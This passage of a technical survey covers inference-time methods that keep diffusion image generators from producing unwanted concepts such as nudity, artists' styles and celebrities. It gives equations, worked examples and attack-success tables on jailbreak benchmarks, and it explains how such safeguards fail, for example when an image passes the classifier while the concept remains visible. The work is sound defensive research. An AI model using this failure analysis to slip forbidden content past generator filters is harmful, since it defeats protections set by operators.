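so the correct push is the fixed one multiplied by the odds that the concept is present. At $x = 2$ in the example the odds are 2,981 to 1, which turns a push of 0.00134 into one of 4. The update rule is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \lambda_0\,\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)}\,(\hat\epsilon_{c} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

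For text-to-image generation, the prediction for the wanted prompt takes the place of the empty one.

The method still needs a value for $p(c \mid x)$, and it gets one by keeping a running estimate. A randomised sampler draws each new latent from a bell curve around a predicted mean. Let $m_c$ be the mean that the concept's prompt predicts, $m$ the ordinary mean and $\sigma_t$ the size of the fresh noise. After each step,

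$$\log p(c \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(c \mid x_t) - \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big(\lVert x_{t-1} - m_c \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - m \rVert^2\Big)$$

The estimate rises if the new latent is closer to the concept's mean than to the ordinary mean. It starts from a low prior, so the push is weak at first. In practice, the raw estimate falls much more easily than it rises, so the method shrinks each change, adds a small upward bias and keeps the result between fixed limits.

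Those limits matter because a small change in an estimate near 1 changes the odds a lot. If we cap the estimate at 0.99 in the example, the odds at $x = 2$ fall from 2,981 to 99, and the push falls from 4 to 0.13. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) add in *Concept Removal Guidance* that the estimate itself is doubtful for open-ended text. In a set of ten image classes, "everything but cats" means the other nine, but "everything but nudity" isn't a single well-defined class.

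The evidence for the method is strongest where classes are clearly defined. Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time from models of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). They used a second model, trained on the forbidden class, to provide $\hat\epsilon_c$. For all four CIFAR10 classes they tested, their method gave better image quality and a more even mix of the other classes than fixed guidance or Safe Latent Diffusion did, at settings where few forbidden images got through.

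Their test on Stable Diffusion 2 was much smaller, with five prompts that imply an object without naming it. For "English breakfast", the negative prompt was either an egg or something irrelevant, such as a skyline. Fixed guidance changed the picture in both cases, while the dynamic version applied almost no guidance for the skyline. The team did not use an object detector to check whether the egg was gone.

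### Pushing away from stored images

A generated image can contain things its prompt doesn't mention. For example, when Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", it reproduced the style of Munch's *The Scream*. Their method, Safe Denoiser, uses example images instead of a negative prompt. With four versions of *The Scream* as examples, it removed Munch's style and kept Barbie.

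The rule follows from the fact that a clean estimate is an average over all the images that fit the noisy latent. Suppose unsafe images make up a share $P$ of that average. Then $\hat z = (1-P)\,\hat z_{\text{safe}} + P\,\hat z_{\text{unsafe}}$, and solving for the safe part gives

$$\hat z_{\text{safe}} = \hat z + \frac{P}{1-P}\,(\hat z - \hat z_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The weight equals the odds in Dynamic Negative Guidance, because $P$ is $p(c \mid x)$. If a quarter of the average comes from unsafe images, the weight is one third.

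The method estimates $\hat z_{\text{unsafe}}$ as an average of $N$ stored unsafe images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the current latent. Computing the exact odds would require going through all the safe training data, so the method instead uses the average likelihood of the latent under the unsafe images, multiplied by a constant that the operator tunes. When it runs alongside a text-based defence, it sets the push to zero below a threshold. It also acts only in the early steps, because a blend of stored images disturbs fine detail later on.

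To suppress nudity, Kim and colleagues stored 515 unsafe images. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, Safe Denoiser alone cut the ASR from 0.962 to 0.633, close to the 0.601 of SAFREE, which works on the prompt's text. Combining the two lowered it to 0.469, so each caught images that the other missed. Generation took an extra 0.02 seconds per image. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method lowered the Ring-A-Bell ASR from 0.304 to 0.203.

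The method is much weaker when the unwanted images are common. A face generator produced women in 64.0% of its images, and using Safe Denoiser to avoid women reduced this only to 55.6%. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) adapt the rule to text generators in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*. They say that the rule assumes a safe set much larger than the unsafe one, and they recommend retraining the model where that assumption fails.

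A 2026 successor builds the push from an energy. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, place a smooth bump around each stored unsafe image $y_i$, so that the energy is high near those images and falls away with distance. Moving down this energy gives the push

$$\frac{2\lambda(t)}{\sigma^2 N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(x - y_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the bumps. For a single image, the push is strongest at distance $\sigma$ and fades further out. It also fades to zero at the image itself, where the bump is flat on top.

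Both papers tested their methods on top of SAFREE, with the same 515 images. The table gives ASRs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID in the last column.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.04 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.29 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.55 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.73 |

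The improvement over Safe Denoiser on Ring-A-Bell is large in percentage terms but comes to about six images out of 79. The first three rows are identical in the two papers, probably because both report the same runs, so the match isn't independent confirmation of those results.

The main new claim in *Safety-Guided Flow* is a theorem that, for a fixed total amount of push, applying it earlier gives a better guarantee of ending outside the unsafe region. The proof assumes that the push points away from the unsafe region near its boundary, and that the model's own motion there is weak. In the experiments, guidance in only the first 20% or 40% of the denoising gave the lowest ASR. Extending the guidance made suppression worse, even when the strength at each step stayed the same and the longer window only added push. The theorem does not predict this, since it implies only that late guidance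 is unnecessary.

These results suggest a drawback of Dynamic Negative Guidance, which starts weak and strengthens only as evidence grows that the unwanted concept is present. This avoids needless changes to harmless images, but the layout may already be settled by the time the evidence is clear, and removing the concept then takes a much larger correction.

Sparse repellency draws a hard boundary around each protected image. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, check whether the clean estimate $\hat z$ has come within a radius $r$ of any protected image $y_k$, and if so add

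$$\sum_k \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r}{\lVert \hat z - y_k \rVert} - 1\right)(\hat z - y_k)$$

For a single image, this is the smallest move that takes the estimate out of the protected ball. The correction is zero most of the time, which let the team protect all 1.2 million ImageNet images at once. The method is better suited to preventing near-copies than to removing a broad concept, because a new nude image doesn't have to be close to any stored one. Kim and colleagues tested sparse repellency and Safe Denoiser on removing chihuahuas from an ImageNet generator. Both succeeded completely, but precision, which measures how realistic the images look, fell from 0.72 to 0.59 with sparse repellency and to 0.62 with Safe Denoiser.

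### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues, in June 2026, went back to prompts but replaced the odds with a score that needs no estimate of "not $c$". At each step it compares three noise predictions:

$$\lVert \hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{c} \rVert^2$$

This number is high when the user's prompt moves the image far from the empty prompt's prediction and close to the unwanted concept's prediction. The full presence score $S$ is a weighted average of this number over the earlier steps plus $k/2$ times its current value, where the operator chooses $k$. The current value serves as a forecast because it is derived from the clean estimate.

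If $S$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the method changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings the score down to $\tau$. With $\Delta = \hat\epsilon_{c} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$, that change is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \frac{S - \tau}{k\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}\,\Delta$$

As a made-up example, suppose the model predicts a single number, which is 0.50 for the empty prompt, 0.35 for the user's prompt and 0.30 for the unwanted concept. With $k = 2$, $\tau = 0$ and earlier steps ignored, $S = 0.15^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.02$ and $\Delta = -0.20$. The weight is then $0.02/(2 \times 0.04) = 0.25$ and the new prediction is 0.40, halfway between the predictions for the empty prompt and the concept. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor above 1, which suppresses the concept more reliably.

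They ran all the methods below themselves on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same sampler. The middle columns give attack success rates (ASRs) for nudity, and the Ring-A-Bell column covers the first of three versions of that prompt set. They measured FID against the unmodified model's own images, so a lower value means harmless pictures changed less.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
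|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.926 | 0.854 | 0.655 | 0.949 | (is the reference) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 0.789 | 0.788 | 0.507 | 0.885 | 62.59 |
| SAFREE | 0.505 | 0.529 | 0.275 | 0.611 | 55.79 |
| Fixed negative guidance | 0.211 | 0.338 | 0.183 | 0.453 | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.183 | 0.139 | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.164 | 36.05 |

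Fixed guidance does far better here than the two-curve example suggests, and it beats Safe Latent Diffusion on every measure. Using the odds to adjust the push dynamically helps greatly on MMA-Diffusion but not on Ring-A-Bell or UnlearnDiffAtk. Concept Removal Guidance has the lowest ASR on three of the four sets and, judging by its FID, usually leaves harmless prompts alone.

Its advantage shrinks on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, it ties with Dynamic Negative Guidance on MMA-Diffusion (both 0.024) and has a slightly worse FID (35.46 against 34.06), but it still does better on P4D (0.060 against 0.132). It is less effective against violence than nudity, leaving an ASR of 0.25 to 0.30 on violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for Dynamic Negative Guidance.

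Choi and colleagues also suppressed Van Gogh's style and asked 30 people to identify the artist. The participants picked Van Gogh for 25.9% of the images, compared with 37.6% under fixed guidance and 83.7% without steering. Chance was 20%. The method still depends on someone choosing the right negative words. For nudity, the team used seven terms, including "Erotic Art" and "Naked".

### Sparing the wanted prompt

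A push away from one concept can damage another that shares features with it. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, subtract only what the two prompts don't share. Inside Flux, at each image position, they compare the vectors $u$ and $v$ that attention draws from the wanted and the negative prompt, and replace $u$ with

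$$u - \alpha\left(v - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u\right)$$

The term in brackets is the part of $v$ at right angles to $u$, so the subtraction leaves the component along $u$ intact.

Their benchmark has 200 cases in which a model habitually adds something the prompt did not request, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom". The method led the runner-up by 18.78% in human ratings. It is well suited to removing these unrequested additions. When the prompt asks for the unwanted concept, however, $u$ and $v$ point in similar directions and little remains to subtract, so these results provide little evidence of how the method would perform on unsafe prompts.

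### Why summed scores miss their target

Summing scores is not exact, because multiplying distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. The error can be large. For example, the product of two bell curves of width 1, centred at $-1$ and $+1$, is a bell curve of width 0.71 centred at 0. If we add noise to each curve first, the centres move inwards but the widths stay at 1, so the two scores sum to $-2x$ at every noise level. This is the score of a bell curve of width 0.71, but at the start of generation the noised product should have a width of almost 1.

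A sampler that follows this sum narrows the spread of the samples too strongly from the beginning. Starting at $a_t = 0.01$ with width 1, the deterministic rule, run in very small steps, ends with a width of 0.1. The samples have the right centre but lose most of their variety.

Conditioning on "not $c$" avoids this problem. It removes one part of a mixture, and adding noise to a mixture is the same as adding noise to each part separately, so the exact odds weight is correct at every noise level. In the two-curve example, fixed guidance cannot achieve this at any strength. A method loses this benefit if it approximates the odds or multiplies them by an extra factor.

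*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), by Yilun Du and colleagues, offers a remedy for the general case. Before moving to the next noise level, the sampler takes several small corrective steps at the current one:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, s(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

Here $s(x)$ is the summed score, $\eta$ is a small step size and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. In the product example, these steps settle at a width of 0.71 at every noise level. This width is wrong for the noised product at the early levels, but only the last level has to be right, and there the summed score is exact. A finite step size leaves a small error, which an accept-or-reject check can remove if the model supplies energy values.

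Corrective steps cannot fix a badly chosen target distribution. Dai and Du point out that a combination of models is only as good as each model's accuracy in the region where the combination puts its probability mass. In the two-curve example, a perfect sampler for fixed guidance would place nearly all samples around $-6$, where a trained network would have seen almost no data. For two bell curves with the same centre and widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, dividing the first by the second raised to the power $\alpha$ gives a valid distribution only if $\alpha\sigma_1^2 < \sigma_2^2$.

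The steps also take a lot of computation. With three prompts, 50 noise levels and five corrections at each level, they would add 750 network runs to the original 150.

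## Steering with an energy function that scores the forming image

Negative guidance takes its push from the model's own noise predictions. A separate network can supply the push instead, by scoring the forming image for how strongly the concept is present. Call that score $E(x)$. The sampler then aims for

$$p_{\text{steered}}(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda E(x)}$$

and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

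$$\nabla_x \log p_{\text{steered}}(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) - \lambda\,\nabla_x E(x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the scoring network supplies the second. When $\lambda$ is positive, the second term weakens the concept by moving the latent towards lower scores, and when $\lambda$ is negative, it strengthens the concept.

Suppose each image is a single number, drawn from a bell curve of width 1 centred at 0, and $E(x) = x$. Since $-x^2/2 - \lambda x$ equals $-(x+\lambda)^2/2$ plus a constant, the steered distribution is the same bell curve centred at $-\lambda$. The centre moves to $-1$ when $\lambda = 1$ and to $+1$ when $\lambda = -1$. With $\lambda = 10$ it moves to $-10$, far outside the data, so the operator has to find a strength that doesn't push samples too far from the data.

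### Scoring an unfinished image

Off-the-shelf scoring networks such as CLIP are trained on finished images and score noisy ones poorly. Energy methods therefore estimate the clean latent from the noisy one, decode it to pixels and score the resulting image. FreeDoM (2023) used this approach to steer images towards a condition. Ahn and colleagues argue that steering images away from a concept had received little attention.

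The gradient has to travel back from the score through the decoder to the clean estimate $\hat z_0$, and from there to the noisy latent. If the method holds the noise prediction fixed, the last link is simple:

$$\nabla_{z_t} E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat z_0} E$$

This multiplies the gradient by 10 when $a_t = 0.01$ and leaves it almost unchanged near the end of sampling. It also avoids differentiating through the denoising network, which would take much more memory. In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) skip the last derivative in the chain and apply the correction directly to the clean estimate. They argue that this also keeps the result closer to the set of realistic images.

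### EGLOCE: one energy to repel, one to retain

EGLOCE, the method of Ahn and colleagues, uses two energies. Let $f$ be the CLIP vector of the decoded clean estimate, $e_c$ the CLIP vector of the unwanted concept's name and $e_p$ that of the user's prompt. With $\cos$ for cosine similarity,

$$E_{\text{rep}} = \cos(f, e_c), \qquad E_{\text{ret}} = -\cos(f, e_p)$$

Lowering the first energy moves the image away from the concept, and lowering the second keeps it close to the prompt. Within a denoising step, the sampler repeats the following update $K$ times before moving on:

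$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - 10\,\nabla E_{\text{rep}} - 5\,\nabla E_{\text{ret}}$$

The default is $K = 3$. Several small updates are meant to avoid the overshooting and distortion that one large update can cause.

EGLOCE steers only from step 35 or 40 until step 20 of the 50 denoising steps, which are numbered down from pure noise. Ahn and colleagues found that steering earlier could cause coloured noise or lose the original content, while steering later had little effect.

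The two energies oppose each other when the prompt names the unwanted concept. If the prompt is only the concept's name, $e_p = e_c$ and the total is $10\cos(f, e_c) - 5\cos(f, e_c)$, so the retention energy cancels half of the repulsion. Removing the retention energy lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.360 to 0.327 on P4D and from 0.496 to 0.473 on MMA-Diffusion, but it also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 31.38 to 30.37.

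Ahn and colleagues tested adding EGLOCE to four existing defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD and RECE change the model's weights, while Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE do not. Each pair of figures below gives the result without EGLOCE, then with it.

| Existing defence | Ring-A-Bell ASR | MMA-Diffusion ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.291 → 0.228 | 0.406 → 0.417 | 13.77 → 13.74 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.557 → 0.519 | 0.912 → 0.892 | 18.77 → 17.40 |
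| RECE | 0.127 → 0.025 | 0.557 → 0.489 | 15.07 → 13.65 |
| SAFREE | 0.165 → 0.127 | 0.529 → 0.496 | 17.12 → 16.26 |

Most of EGLOCE's gains are small. On 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, it improves on SAFREE by three images and on RECE by eight, the clearest success. It can't make up for a weak defence, since Safe Latent Diffusion still fails on nine in ten MMA-Diffusion prompts with EGLOCE added.

Results in the paper's supplement make even these gains doubtful. At the default settings, the results for SAFREE with EGLOCE are almost identical to those for SAFREE alone: 0.165 on Ring-A-Bell, 0.529 on MMA-Diffusion and an FID of 20.68 on the smaller caption set. Either someone mislabelled those rows, or EGLOCE had almost no effect in those runs. With weaker energies (strengths of 6 and 3), the Ring-A-Bell ASR was 0.228, worse than for SAFREE alone.

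Raising $K$, the number of updates per step, from 3 to 7 lowered the ASR on P4D from 0.360 to 0.267 and on MMA-Diffusion from 0.496 to 0.445, while FID improved slightly. A higher $K$ takes longer, because every update needs another decoding and another forward and backward pass through CLIP, and Ahn and colleagues also saw artefacts at high $K$. Starting earlier, at step 45, lowered the MMA-Diffusion ASR to 0.359, but they attribute much of that drop to damaged images in which the detector no longer recognised anything.

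### Modular Energy Steering: a score with a gate

Tan and colleagues score the image at every step but intervene only if the score indicates that the concept is probably present. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues had already used such a gate in 2025, with a fixed cut-off of 0.23 on CLIP similarity. They reasoned that a scorer is least reliable on images unlike those it was built to detect, so its gradients on those images are mostly noise.

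Tan and colleagues turn CLIP into a yes-or-no classifier with two lists of phrases. For nudity, the first list holds the 17 unwanted words and the second holds the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of everyday things. With $f$ as the image's CLIP vector, $y_m$ as the vectors of the $M$ unwanted phrases and $\tau$ as a constant that CLIP learned in training, the score for the first list is

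$$L^{+} = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{f\cdot y_m/\tau}\right)$$

The second list gives $L^{-}$ in the same way. The logit is $\ell = L^{+} - L^{-}$, and the corresponding probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$.

As a made-up example with $\tau = 0.01$, suppose two unwanted phrases have similarities of 0.25 and 0.20 to the image, and two harmless ones have 0.22 and 0.18. Then $L^{+} = 24.31$, $L^{-} = 21.32$ and $\ell = 2.99$, so the classifier gives $p = 0.95$. The closest unwanted phrase leads the closest harmless one by only 0.03, but dividing by $\tau$ magnifies small differences.

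The second version replaces CLIP with InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. The program asks it "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" The logit is the difference between the model's log probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This version doesn't need a list of harmless concepts.

Each denoising step then runs as follows.

1. Take the ordinary guided step to the next noisy latent.
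2. Compute a clean estimate from that new latent, reusing the score already computed, and decode it.
3. Compute the logit $\ell$ and the probability $p$.
4. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, continue with the latent unchanged.
5. Otherwise, add some fresh noise and subtract $10\,p\,\nabla\ell$ from the latent.

The factor $p$ in the last step makes the update increase the probability of "not $c$", because differentiating the formula for $p$ gives $\nabla \log(1-p) = -p\,\nabla\ell$. The update therefore pushes hardest where $p$ is highest. The effective energy is $-\log(1-p)$, although Tan and colleagues define it as $\log p(c \mid x)$, which would lead to the same target as fixed negative guidance, with its weak push exactly where the concept is strongest. The update is still not exact conditioning, because the strength is 10 instead of 1 and CLIP's $p$ is only a rough estimate.

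This method works only if the scorer can detect the concept before the layout is settled. Tan and colleagues compared a set of 100 safe and unsafe prompts and found that the average scores from both CLIP and InternVL2 separated the two groups early in generation. Celebrities' faces were recognisable by step 10 of 50.

### Results and costs

The table gives attack success rates for nudity, FID on 30,000 captions and the time per image on one graphics card.

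| Generator | Scorer | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | none | 0.934 | 0.747 | 0.952 | 0.676 | 20.50 | 4.0 |
| SD 1.4 | CLIP | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.155 | 0.218 | 20.73 | 6.7 |
| SD 1.4 | InternVL2-8B | 0.112 | 0.013 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 21.11 | 10.3 |
| SD 3 | none | 0.701 | 0.620 | 0.639 | 0.570 | 29.04 | not given |
| SD 3 | CLIP | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.137 | 0.176 | 56.26 | not given |
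| SD 3.5 | none | 0.585 | 0.684 | 0.719 | 0.458 | 25.60 | not given |
| SD 3.5 | CLIP | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 35.28 | not given |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both scorers suppress most of the nudity and barely worsen FID. The larger model does clearly better than CLIP on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, but generation takes 2.6 times as long as without steering, compared with 1.7 times for CLIP. SAFREE took 5.3 seconds in the same test.

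Tan and colleagues call the near doubling of FID on Stable Diffusion 3 slight. The method changes the latent only when $p$ exceeds 0.5; otherwise the image is identical to the unsteered one. FID on ordinary captions can therefore change only if $p$ exceeds 0.5 for some of them, so CLIP must have produced many false positives on this model's clean estimates. The CLIP score fell only from 32.01 to 31.26, which suggests that the images still showed the right things but looked less natural. All three generators used a steering strength of 10, and tuning it for each might help.

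A bigger scorer isn't reliably better, so an operator has to test the exact one they will use. Tan and colleagues tried four sizes each of CLIP and InternVL2 as the scorer on 1,000 captions. Most gave an FID of about 75, but the smallest InternVL2, with one billion parameters, gave a worse 143. The four-billion version preserved image quality but had the highest attack success rate of the InternVL2 models on every prompt set. On UnlearnDiffAtk, for example, its rate was 0.204, compared with 0.049 for the two-billion version.

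Adding a target only requires adding a phrase to the list. Tan and colleagues suppressed up to 18 of 20 celebrities at once and report that the model still generated the other two. But the averaging in $L^{+}$ sets a limit. If an image matches one name in a list of 18, the average is about 18 times smaller than it would be for that name alone, and $\ell$ drops by $\log 18 = 2.9$. In the made-up example above, that would reduce $p$ from 0.95 to 0.52, which barely opens the gate. Real celebrity portraits evidently have a high enough $\ell$ to withstand this drop, but they might not withstand the larger drop from a list of thousands of names.

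### When the score falls and the picture stays the same

Gradient descent on a neural network's input is also the standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An energy method applies the same procedure to its scorer, so it can reach a low energy while the concept it was meant to suppress remains clearly visible.

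Ahn and colleagues found such cases, in which the CLIP similarity to the unwanted concept dropped while the image looked practically the same. They warn that the added noise can also make the original classifier fail to detect content that is still there, and they leave finding a more robust energy to future work. Tan and colleagues report that their steered images sometimes contain fine, high-frequency texture. They suspect that the latent has left the path the sampler would normally follow. Adversarial noise often looks like this too, so the texture may be partly a sign that the scorer is rating the image wrongly.

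Both teams measured nudity with NudeNet, which has no connection with CLIP, so a drop in ASR from 0.95 to 0.16 is very unlikely to be an artifact of CLIP's scoring. The celebrity results are weaker evidence because one CLIP model steered the images and a smaller CLIP model from the same developer judged whether the face was gone. The second model may well make the same mistakes as the first, and the paper reports no human ratings of the faces.

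A scorer can also fail to detect the concept, as CLIP largely does with brushwork. When Ahn and colleagues added EGLOCE to other defences against Van Gogh's style, the share of images that ChatGPT matched to the artist barely changed. It stayed at 1.00 for both Safe Latent Diffusion and RECE, rose from 0.20 to 0.25 for ESD, and fell from 0.05 to 0 for SAFREE. EGLOCE worked somewhat better on objects. Adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion cut the share of images recognised as English springers from 0.40 to 0.10 and the share recognised as churches from 0.90 to 0.70. Crosses and steeples disappeared from some of the buildings.

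A poorly chosen list of concepts can make steering fail even if the scorer works. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues tested three lists on I2P prompts tagged for sexual content, violence or harassment, generating about 16,000 images for each setting. When they used the list "violence, nudity, NSFW, harmful" and applied only the best-matching concept at each step, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 15.9% to 5.3%, compared with 4.0% for ESD. The share that the broader Q16 classifier marked as inappropriate fell only from 30.8% to 27.9%. A list taken from Stable Diffusion's safety filter cut nudity to 6.6% but raised the Q16 share to 35.9%. They suggest this may be because the filter's list covers only sexual content and because the lower-quality images it produced looked more disturbing.

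### Energies that are trained for the purpose

An energy trained on the concept itself might avoid some of CLIP's blind spots. This idea predates today's image generators. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) trained separate energies for facial attributes and combined them to generate, for example, faces that were both smiling and male. They also combined energies to express "or" and "not".

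CoBELa gives each concept its own energy on top of a frozen generator. It first appeared as the work of Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, and a revision followed under another title, *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The first version works on a vector $v$ inside the generator and adds up the energies of eight facial attributes:

$$E(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\, e_k(v)$$

A single network outputs all the $e_k$. It is trained with two losses. One fits the gradient of the summed energy to the score of noised vectors, and the other trains each $e_k$ to classify its attribute, using labels from an existing face classifier. To edit an image, the user sets $w_k = 1$ to turn an attribute on or $w_k = -0.001$ to turn it off, and the program adjusts $v$ to lower the weighted energy. The negative weight is much smaller, perhaps because a subtracted energy has no minimum.

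CoBELa's frozen generator is StyleGAN2, which produces a face in a single pass and is not a diffusion model. The method runs diffusion only over the vector $v$. Kim and colleagues found that the generated faces had the intended attributes 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for an earlier method, with nearly the same FID. They show negation only in sample pictures.

Little published work trains an energy for one concept on top of a frozen text-to-image diffusion model. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) comes close. It splits a trained generator in two and inserts a small network that predicts concepts and lets a user change them. According to *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation*, such bottlenecks suit single-pass generators better than diffusion models, which would have to pass through them at every step. That paper instead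 builds the concepts into the latent space where the diffusion runs. *Energy-Based Conceptual Diffusion Model* also aims to control generation through the probabilities of single concepts, such as a bird's "black bill". The closest match may be a 2023 method by Yoon and colleagues. As Carvajal Reyes and colleagues describe it, the method guides the sampler with a classifier trained on human feedback about undesirable images.

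Another approach replaces the whole diffusion model with one that outputs an energy. Training such a model directly is unstable, partly because every training update has to differentiate the network twice. Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from an ordinary trained model and fit an energy to its score $s$:

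$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla E_\theta(z_t) + s(z_t) \big\rVert^2$$

The fit loses the part of the original arrows that an energy can't produce. Thornton and colleagues found that this part is small in a well-trained model, except near the end of generation. On CIFAR-10, their distilled model had an FID of 3.01, compared with 6.17 for an energy trained directly and 2.21 for the original model.

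When every latent has an energy value, the sampler can use these values to compare images as well as move them. Thornton and colleagues generated a batch in parallel, weighted each image by its energies, copied those with high weights and dropped the others. This let them combine a model of men with a model of people wearing glasses, but the copying repeated some faces in a batch of 64. They generated only images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, and left negation to future work.

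Subtraction does work in a simple setting. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) trained one energy on wanted clusters of points in a plane and another on separate, unwanted clusters, then sampled from the first minus 0.35 times the second. Of 5,000 samples, 4,973 landed near the wanted clusters and none near the unwanted ones. Combining concepts in images is harder. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) added energies for two object classes and counted a success when a classifier put both among its top five guesses. With one model, the explicit energy succeeded for 24.2% of images, while summing the arrows without an energy succeeded for 12.5%. With a stronger model, the gap narrowed to 31.8% against 29.4%.

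### What a barrier function can guarantee

Energy guidance makes the concept less likely without ruling it out. Control engineers use barrier functions to enforce hard limits, such as keeping a robot arm away from a wall. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) applies them to diffusion and flow-matching models. A function $h(x)$ defines the safe images as those with $h(x) \ge 0$. Pure noise nearly always violates this condition, so the method relaxes it to $h(x) \ge -\epsilon_t$, where the allowance $\epsilon_t$ starts large enough to cover the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the last step. If the noise starts at $h = -4$ and the allowance shrinks evenly from 4, the latent must satisfy $h \ge -2$ halfway through and $h \ge 0$ at the end.

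Write $\tilde h_t = h(x_t) + \epsilon_t$. At each step the sampler makes the smallest push that ensures

$$\tilde h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_{\text{now}}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the latent may approach the limit. As long as $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is at most 1, a value that starts at zero or above can never become negative. At the last step the allowance is gone, so $h \ge 0$ holds for certain. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the safe set or about the generator. It does require the sampler to meet the condition exactly, whereas the working program solves a linear approximation and has no proven bound on the accumulated error.

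In one test, a pixel-based model of bedrooms was steered to reproduce a given picture of a window at a fixed place in every image. It succeeded every time and generated a plausible room around the window. Over 500 images, a measure of variety in the rest of the picture fell from 7.35 to about 6.6. Gadginmath and colleagues also prove that a push of a given size distorts the distribution less when the noise is strong, as it is early in generation. This agrees with *Safety-Guided Flow*'s finding that early guidance works best. Early guidance is harder to use with CLIP, however, because at that stage CLIP can score only a blurry estimate of the clean image.

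The guarantee covers only what $h$ measures, which for pixel colours is exactly what the user wants. In a latent diffusion model, the constraint applies to the decoded image while the sampler moves the latent, and Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate then holds only up to the decoder's reconstruction error. For nudity or a person's identity, $h$ would have to come from a classifier, for example as a threshold minus the CLIP score. The theorem would then guarantee a low CLIP score, but not that the concept is absent from the image. The smallest change that gets an image past a classifier's threshold is, almost by definition, an adversarial example, so a sampler could meet every condition and still draw the forbidden concept.

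## Steering with vectors added to internal activations

An energy method runs a second network on the unfinished image at many of the denoising steps. A steering vector is a fixed direction in the diffusion model's activations that corresponds to a concept. With this method, most of the computation happens before generation, and during generation the program only has to add or subtract the vector.

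1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach".
2. Run the model on both prompts from the same starting noise and record the activations at the chosen layers and steps.
3. Average the activations with the concept, average those without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, usually rescaled to length 1, is the steering vector. Some methods instead train the vector by gradient descent.
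4. During generation, subtract the vector at those layers to weaken the concept, or add it to strengthen the concept.
5. Choose the strength by testing prompts with and without the concept.

### What the strength does to an activation

Suppose an activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the concept's unit vector is $s = (1, 0)$. Their dot product, 3, measures how much of the concept the activation contains. A common rule removes the concept in proportion to that amount:

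$$h' = h - \beta\,(h \cdot s)\,s$$

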